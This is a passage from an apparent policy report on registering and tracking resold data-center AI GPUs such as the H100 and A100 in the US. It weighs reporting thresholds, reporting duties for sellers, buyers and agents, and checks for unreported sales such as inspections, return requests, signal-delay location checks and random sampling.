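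Thresholds let more GPUs go unrecorded with each resale. Suppose the small cloud company closes and sells its 256 GPUs in eight lots of 32. Every lot is below the threshold of 64, so none of the sales appears in the records. The authority has now lost track of 352 of the original 512 GPUs, or 69%, even though everyone has obeyed the law.

### Which chips to cover

The simplest approach is to borrow the definition in Huizenga's June amendment. It covers items under export classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced chips and the computers that contain them, along with related classifications and "substantially similar" items. It excludes ordinary processors, most network chips, and GPUs not designed or marketed for data centers. The amendment also directs Commerce to keep the definition up to date.

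Manufacturers and exporters already use these classifications, and the data-center limit exempts people who sell gaming cards. But a founder closing a startup is unlikely to know what 3A090 means, and the phrase "substantially similar" would invite legal disputes. A published list of model names would help such sellers more. The list could lag behind new products, so it works best as a guide to the legal definition rather than a replacement for it.

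A rule that leaves out gaming cards would also miss some hardware used for AI, since Chinese buyers have adapted some of these cards for that purpose. But including them would add a huge number of small sales by private individuals, which doesn't seem worthwhile unless there is evidence that used gaming cards matter to smugglers.

It is less clear whether the rule should cover older chips. Dropping the A100 would reduce paperwork for a six-year-old chip that scores barely above the export threshold. However, the price of A100 servers in China tripled in 2026, which suggests that age alone is a bad reason to stop tracking a chip. Lawmakers could let the agency remove a model once its performance and foreign demand for it were both insignificant.

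### Thresholds per sale or per year

The right threshold depends on the rule's purpose. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, want policymakers to know who has the computing power for large AI models, which require thousands of specialized chips. For that purpose, missing a sale of four H100s does no harm. But a smuggler can buy four GPUs from each of 15 laboratories and export all 60 together. A rule against smuggling therefore needs a much lower threshold, or one that also counts the buyer's earlier purchases.

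A per-sale threshold is easy to apply, because the seller can tell from the invoice whether a report is due, but it is also easy to avoid. In the example, the broker could split his two large sales into eight sales of fewer than 64 GPUs each. The startup's report would then be the only one, and the authority would believe that the broker still had all 512.

A yearly threshold makes splitting sales less useful, but the order of the sales still matters. If the broker sold his small lots first, the sixteenth would bring his total to 64 and trigger the rule. The first 15 lots, or 60 GPUs, would go unreported unless the rule required him to report them afterwards. Sellers would also have to keep a running count, which is routine for a dealer but easy for a company that sells a few servers each spring to forget.

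A seller could still divide the sales among several companies that he controls. BIS's new data-center rule offers a model for preventing this. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds up computing capacity across "linked" data centers that share resources as a single system. A notification rule could likewise add up the sales of companies under common ownership. This would make the rule fairer, but harder for an honest business with several subsidiaries to apply.

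The rule could also set its threshold by processing performance instead of the number of GPUs. Sixty-four H100s have about the same total processing performance as 200 A100s, so sellers of older chips could sell more of them before reporting. A performance threshold would reflect what the chips can do better than a count does, but a small seller would need a calculator or a table from the agency to use it.

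### Reports by the seller, the buyer or both

The seller knows what it is selling and can report the sale immediately, but a failed startup may dissolve before anyone notices that it didn't report. A buyer normally intends to stay in business and has a reason to prove that it owns the hardware. However, a smuggler who buys GPUs has a reason to hide the purchase, so a rule that relied only on buyers would miss the sales the authority most needs to know about.

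Requiring both sides to confirm solves much of this, but it raises the number of filings in the example from 27 to 54. If the foreign reseller doesn't confirm the sale of the 160 exported GPUs, the broker also remains the recorded owner of hardware he no longer has. The rule could let him close the entry with proof of export, but then a smuggler could do the same with a false export record.

A buyer's confirmation doesn't prove possession either, because a broker who moves sealed pallets won't power up each H100 to check its built-in key. At best, he will compare the labels with the list. Lawmakers could accept this weaker confirmation from dealers and require the electronic check only from the company that eventually installs the GPUs.

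If two reports for every sale seem too many, requiring only dealers to report their purchases and sales is a reasonable compromise. Many one-off sellers sell to a dealer, who can file for both sides. Direct sales between two users would still go unreported, and nobody knows how common they are.

### Trustees, lenders and agents

Naming trustees and lenders in the law would remove the uncertainty about them. These sellers usually have lawyers and must already send notices or produce a statement of what they sold, so a report would fit into work they do anyway.

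The main argument against including bankruptcy trustees is that creditors would pay for the reporting. The trustee's servers may be unplugged, with no employees left who know the password, so a technician would have to read the serial numbers from the GPUs' labels. At half an hour per server, this would take 32 hours for 512 GPUs in 64 servers. That labor would cost little compared with an $11.3 million sale, but reading labels could cost too much in a sale of a few old A100s. The trustee could instead report the buyer and quantity at the time of sale and let the buyer add serial numbers after installation, though by then a dishonest buyer could have sent some of the GPUs elsewhere.

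An assignment would add a 28th transfer to the example, and the authority would learn from the report only that the startup was closing. Treating the assignee as a continuation of the startup would avoid that report. But a lender that seizes GPUs and rents them out should have to report even without a sale.

The number of sales a rule reaches changes most when the broker acts as an agent. If the broker had worked on commission and never owned the 512 GPUs, the startup would have made 26 sales directly to the same buyers. A rule requiring dealers to report their sales would have covered none of these instead of all 26, because the startup isn't a dealer. A broker could therefore avoid reporting by switching to a commission contract.

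A rule could cover anyone who arranges a sale for payment. For exported chips, the optional federal record in Huizenga's amendment goes further, extending to anyone involved in a chip's "physical security", which could include a company that employs warehouse guards.

Requiring agents to report as well would close a large gap, but a batch of GPUs that passes through three agents could produce three extra reports of one sale, often without serial numbers. It might be enough to give agents the lighter duty of obtaining proof that the owner has reported the sale before they collect a commission. One-off sellers would then learn about the rule when they need to follow it. Online marketplaces could also require this proof, although a site such as eBay would first have to recognize which listings contain covered GPUs.

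### Chips sold before the rule begins

A registry that started with new chips would be easier to administer. Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. But the registry would miss all 27 transfers in the example, because the startup's H100s would already be in use when the rule began.

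A second option is to enroll each GPU at its next reported sale, so the startup's report would create the first entry for all 512 GPUs. This would cover the used market immediately and require nothing of owners until they sell. But the authority would have to trust the startup's claim to own the GPUs or ask Nvidia or the server maker, whose records may show only the first customer.

The broadest option would require every owner to register its GPUs by a set date. After that, an unregistered H100 would look suspicious, and a careful buyer would refuse it. Large owners could probably comply. BIS already requires inventory logs and two reports a year from data centers in a program for approved foreign customers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. But thousands of laboratories and small companies with no plans to sell their GPUs would also have to file. A smuggler could also register GPUs that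 had left the country long ago, making them appear to still be in the United States.

Enrolling GPUs at their next sale seems the better way to begin, because it puts the work on companies that are already preparing invoices. Large owners could enroll their existing stock later.

### If only honest sellers report

Smugglers won't file truthful reports, so a notification rule might burden honest firms and miss the sales it was written for.

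Reporting would burden some sellers more than others. In the example, all 27 reports might cost $2,700 to prepare, about 0.02% of what the GPUs are worth. A badly designed penalty could cost sellers more. Under Huizenga's amendment, any breach counts as a breach of the main export-control statute, which allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. The startup could therefore be fined up to $22.5 million for failing to report its sale. A startup that had dissolved couldn't pay that, and it would be too harsh a penalty for a solvent company that forgot a form. A small fixed fine for late reports and heavy penalties for deliberate lies would be better.

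The main reply to the objection is that reports from honest sellers also contain information about dishonest buyers. Suppose the small cloud company in the example is a front that sends its 256 H100s to China. The broker doesn't know this and truthfully reports the sale. The front reports nothing, so it remains the last known holder. If an investigator finds one of the GPUs in a smuggler's warehouse, the broker's report shows which company to question.

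The authority can also ask the company where its 256 GPUs are without waiting for that to happen. The company then has to show them, name a buyer or explain how it lost them. The authority can check each answer, and prosecutors can charge the company for a false one, which is easier to prove than a secret export.

Reports from several honest firms can also reveal a buyer's total purchases, which no single firm could see. If a front company buys 60 H100s from each of ten dealers, each dealer sees a medium-sized customer, but the authority can add up the reports and find that 600 H100s are going to a company that may have no data center.

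A notification rule covering every seller might have worked in the case of Hao Global. The company would have had to either name the American customers it claimed to have or appear to be holding a large amount of expensive, unused hardware. Because the case involved new chips, it is stronger evidence for a rule covering all sales than for one covering only used GPUs.

A notification rule can help stop a diversion only if someone reads and compares the reports before a diverted chip turns up. After that, the reports can only help explain what happened. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap.

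The last known holder may also be no help in tracing the GPUs. A front company can exist for six months, list a director who knows nothing and close before anyone calls. Or the last report may come from a dealer who sold four GPUs to a laboratory, where an honest scientist then sold them for cash to a stranger and can't remember the buyer's name. Requiring every seller to report would help in the second case only if the scientist knew about the requirement.

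Physical evidence can mislead the authority too. The fake equipment in the Super Micro case was allegedly non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A front company with such resources could confirm every purchase on record and pass a careless inspector's visit.

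Once the GPUs are in China, American investigators will rarely be able to read their serial numbers, so many traces would never begin. The reply also fails for the 160 GPUs in the example if the foreign reseller resells them in a country that won't help. The broker's report would identify the reseller, but the authority might have no way to make him answer questions.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. They expect checks of export documents alone to work mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication. Sale reports would probably have a similar limit. The reports would make it harder for a small trader to collect used GPUs from dealers unnoticed, but a well-financed network could still set up a convincing front company or pay more to buy from owners who don't report.

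## How unreported sales could be found

When a seller doesn't report a sale as a notification rule requires, the register becomes inaccurate. To detect the sale, an authority has to notice that a GPU has left its registered location or changed owners. It could compare the register with repair requests, inspect buildings, order owners to send in particular GPUs, or measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal. The table shows how each method would handle a registered GPU sold without a report and, in the last column, a GPU that was never registered.

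| Method | Buyer keeps it in a box | Buyer runs it offline | Sold without moving | Never registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and warranty matching | Missed, because an unused GPU rarely needs repair | Missed until it breaks | Found if the new owner requests a repair | Found if anyone requests a repair |
| Inspection of the registered owner | Found, unless the owner claims to store it elsewhere | Same | Found only if inspectors ask who owns it | Found only if it is in the building |
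| Return request | Found, unless the seller can borrow it back | Same | Missed if the new owner helps | Missed |
| Signal delay | No answer, as with an honest owner's stored GPU | No answer | Missed | Usually missed |

### Repair and warranty requests

A manufacturer normally asks for the serial number before it repairs or replaces a GPU. If a laboratory in Ohio sends in a GPU that the register assigns to a startup in California, an unreported sale has probably taken place. The authority would need Nvidia and the server makers to share the serial number and customer's name from each request. Nobody has published what this would cost, but comparing two lists by computer should be cheap.

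Checking GPUs sent in for repair would find few unreported sales. At the failure rate Meta recorded, about 6% a year, 1,000 GPUs sold without a report would produce about 60 failures in the first year. Many A100s are also out of warranty, and a smuggler can use an independent repair shop that doesn't report repairs. The method would mostly catch careless owners, along with some innocent ones whose hosting company or maintenance contractor sent in the GPU for them. Warranty replacements would also need their own entries, because the customer often gets back a GPU with a different serial number.

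### On-site inspection

Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure in which the company submits its inventory with serial numbers, a map of its racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then check a random sample of GPUs against the inventory and photograph them. Reading the serial numbers is quick, but inspectors can get stronger proof by powering up a chip and testing its built-in key, which takes longer.

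BIS doesn't have the lists it would need for this. Its export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it still has. Without a list, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the GPUs that should be in it. Inspectors can also come across unregistered GPUs, which the authority couldn't find by drawing numbers from its own register.

Visits take a lot of staff time, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Visits also need to come as a surprise. Rehman objects that the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits, which would let a company move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise recommends short notice and random timing. Asking a company for its documents just before each visit could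 warn it that auditors are coming. An authority could avoid this by collecting inventories from large owners every year, whether or not it plans to visit them.

Prosecutors allege that companies have already deceived inspectors with fake equipment. To prevent this, Avellar and Grunewald propose checking the credentials of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, testing whether the equipment works, and examining labels and serial-number stickers for tampering.

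Video is cheaper. An employee can walk through the data center with a camera while an auditor says which rack to open, or the authority can install fixed cameras, as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The main danger is an AI-generated live feed, so the auditor should make requests nobody could have prepared for. A ten-minute video call seems about right for a laboratory with four H100s, where permanent cameras would be far more than it needs.

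### Ordering an owner to send in a chip

Instead of sending an inspector, the authority can make a return request. It picks a serial number at random and gives the registered owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that GPU to the authority. Avellar and Grunewald designed this for exported chips, which owners would send by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that had left the country would be hard to deliver in time, and a late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

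The method needs a registry, secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a label moved from another chip. Avellar and Grunewald don't estimate its cost, but they suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend owners a spare GPU in the meantime. For newer systems, it may have to lend more than a GPU, because some H100s and most Blackwell rack systems combine GPUs with CPUs on one board.

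This check also covers GPUs stored in boxes, since the owner has to produce the GPU whether or not anyone is using it. But meeting the deadline is better evidence of where the GPU is than of who owns it. If the robotics laboratory from the earlier example had sold its four H100s to another laboratory across town, it could borrow one back the same afternoon. The authority should therefore also make the owner sign a statement that it still owns the GPU. A seller who merely forgot to file a form will usually admit it when asked to sign, and lying in the statement is a more serious offense than failing to report the sale.

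### Location checks by signal delay

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a request and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal had to cover the distance twice. Using several servers in known places can narrow down the chip's location. The chip signs its reply with its private key so that another chip can't reply in its place.

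Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They expect manufacturers to provide both. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Because the A100 lacks the built-in key, much of the current used market would need a different method.

A cheat could hide a chip's location by sending the signal on a roundabout route, make a distant chip look closer by using fast private lines, or take over one of the servers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider theft of the private key the main security problem, since whoever has the key can fake the chip's location.

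Nvidia now requires specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses signal delay and other data from the servers to locate GPUs. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait, and it can't distinguish two companies in the same business park.

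This method detects smuggling, and finds unreported sales only incidentally. If a GPU changes owner inside the same data center, its responses stay the same. A GPU that stops responding may be on its way to Shenzhen or in a broker's warehouse waiting for a customer.

### How many chips to check

Checking every registered GPU would be impractical, but a small random sample can be enough to find an unreported sale. Suppose a share p of the registered GPUs has been sold without a report. One GPU drawn at random has no unreported sale with probability 1 − p, and n of them all have none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one unreported sale is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

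If p is 5%, 59 checks give a chance of about 95%. If p is 1%, the authority needs 299 checks for the same chance, and at 0.1% it needs 2,995. The size of the register hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 checks work as well for a million GPUs as for 10,000.

If all 59 GPUs are in order, the authority can be fairly confident that the share sold without a report is below 5%, but 5% of a million GPUs is still 50,000. Finding one unreported sale among the 59 would also leave the total uncertain, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

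The formula also assumes that a check always exposes an unreported sale. If sellers can evade detection in half of the checks by borrowing GPUs back or passing off replicas, a true share of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the authority needs 119 checks instead of 59.

More importantly, the sample has to be random. Owners can't choose which GPUs are checked, and officials can't pick the ones near the consulate for convenience. Inspectors shouldn't save on travel by checking all 59 in one building, because GPUs in one building usually have one owner, who has either been honest about most of them or not. Inspectors would learn a lot about that company but very little about the rest of the register.

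Checks are more likely to expose a company if officials already suspect it and can target its GPUs. Suppose the 256 H100s owned by the front company in the earlier example are among 100,000 GPUs on the register. If all 256 have gone to China and every other owner is honest, 59 random checks have only a 14% chance of drawing one of them. But if officials suspect the company and ask to check five of its GPUs, chosen at random, they have a 97% chance of exposing it even if it has sold only half. The authority would do well to draw some checks from the whole register and aim the rest at owners that look suspicious.

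*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data center that trains the most advanced models needs so many chips. The argument is convincing when a buyer collects thousands of chips from registered owners, but audits wouldn't help much in finding a laboratory's sale of four GPUs.

The authority can sample only GPUs that are on the register. This is a particular problem if owners enroll their GPUs only at the next sale, which otherwise seemed the easiest way to begin, because an owner who ignores the rule then never creates an entry. The authority's checks could all find no violations while a large unreported trade continued.

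### Too many broken chips

If an owner has secretly sold a GPU and then gets a return request, the obvious excuse is that the GPU broke. An authority could compare how many GPUs an owner declares broken with how many normally break.

The best recent replacement figures for the A100 and H100 come from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,056 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they no longer started, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. Avellar and Grunewald calculate a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year from these figures. They use it to argue that data centers already swap chips and could cope with return requests, but it also gives a baseline for judging how many GPUs a company reports as broken. A company with 2,000 GPUs would expect to replace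 nine a year, so if it declared 100 broken, somebody should ask to see them.

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on six replacements, and the true rate for a system like Delta could easily be 0.2% or 1%. Delta's GPUs also ran under fairly mild conditions, with liquid cooling and average use of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The A100 figures exclude an early testing period in which the operators replaced a good deal of hardware.

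Other systems have had much higher failure rates. At Meta's rate of 6%, the same company would have about 120 failures a year, and its 100 broken GPUs would look normal. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses data from the older Titan supercomputer, where roughly 30% of GPUs failed each year between 2012 and 2019. The rates differ partly because the sources define failure differently. Cui and colleagues recorded over 16,000 critical errors on Delta, nearly all of which were resolved without a replacement.

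Even a reliable baseline would be weak evidence by itself, because owners also retire GPUs that work. A company that upgrades may remove 500 entries from the register in a week and mark them all "end of life". The form should at least have separate boxes for broken, retired and sold. A dishonest owner could also stay under the limit. An owner with 2,000 GPUs could invent nine extra failures a year, sell nine working H100s for about $200,000, and still report a breakage rate under 1%.

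A high number of reported GPU failures is a reason to ask the owner about them, and the answer is usually easy to check. An owner with 100 failed GPUs should have repair requests, error logs, a recycler's receipt or the boards themselves.

### The argument over feasibility

The chip industry and Congress disagree mostly about location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubts that tracking can work, while Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it can.

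Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud companies supports Foster's account, but only for recent chips that are online and whose operators cooperate. The association's complaint that the technology is untested is still fair. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective, but their rating is a judgment, not the result of trials against someone trying to cheat. The complaint is much weaker against inspections, because an inspector can simply read a serial number.

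Foster wants to go further and, according to Newsroom America, plans a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. An unregistered GPU might then be useless to its buyer, which would close the largest gap in all the methods above. But whoever runs the licensing system could shut down a data center by mistake, and it is unclear how the requirement could apply to the millions of chips already in use.

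### What BIS can afford

The $450 million requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would have to pay for controls on all kinds of goods. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024. The agency had roughly 500 to 600 employees in the mid-2020s, and its current headcount is unclear.

Such a budget could easily cover the sampling itself. If each return request cost $1,000, a made-up but generous figure, 299 of them would cost about $300,000. Investigating why a GPU didn't arrive would cost more, perhaps in a country where the investigator can't compel anyone to answer. If an authority sent out 299 requests but had no one to follow up the failures, owners would soon learn to ignore the requests.

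Avellar and Grunewald would therefore leave much of the checking to private auditors accredited by BIS. No such system exists yet. If the inspected companies choose and pay their auditors, the system would have the same weakness as the recycling certificates, since an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the customer.
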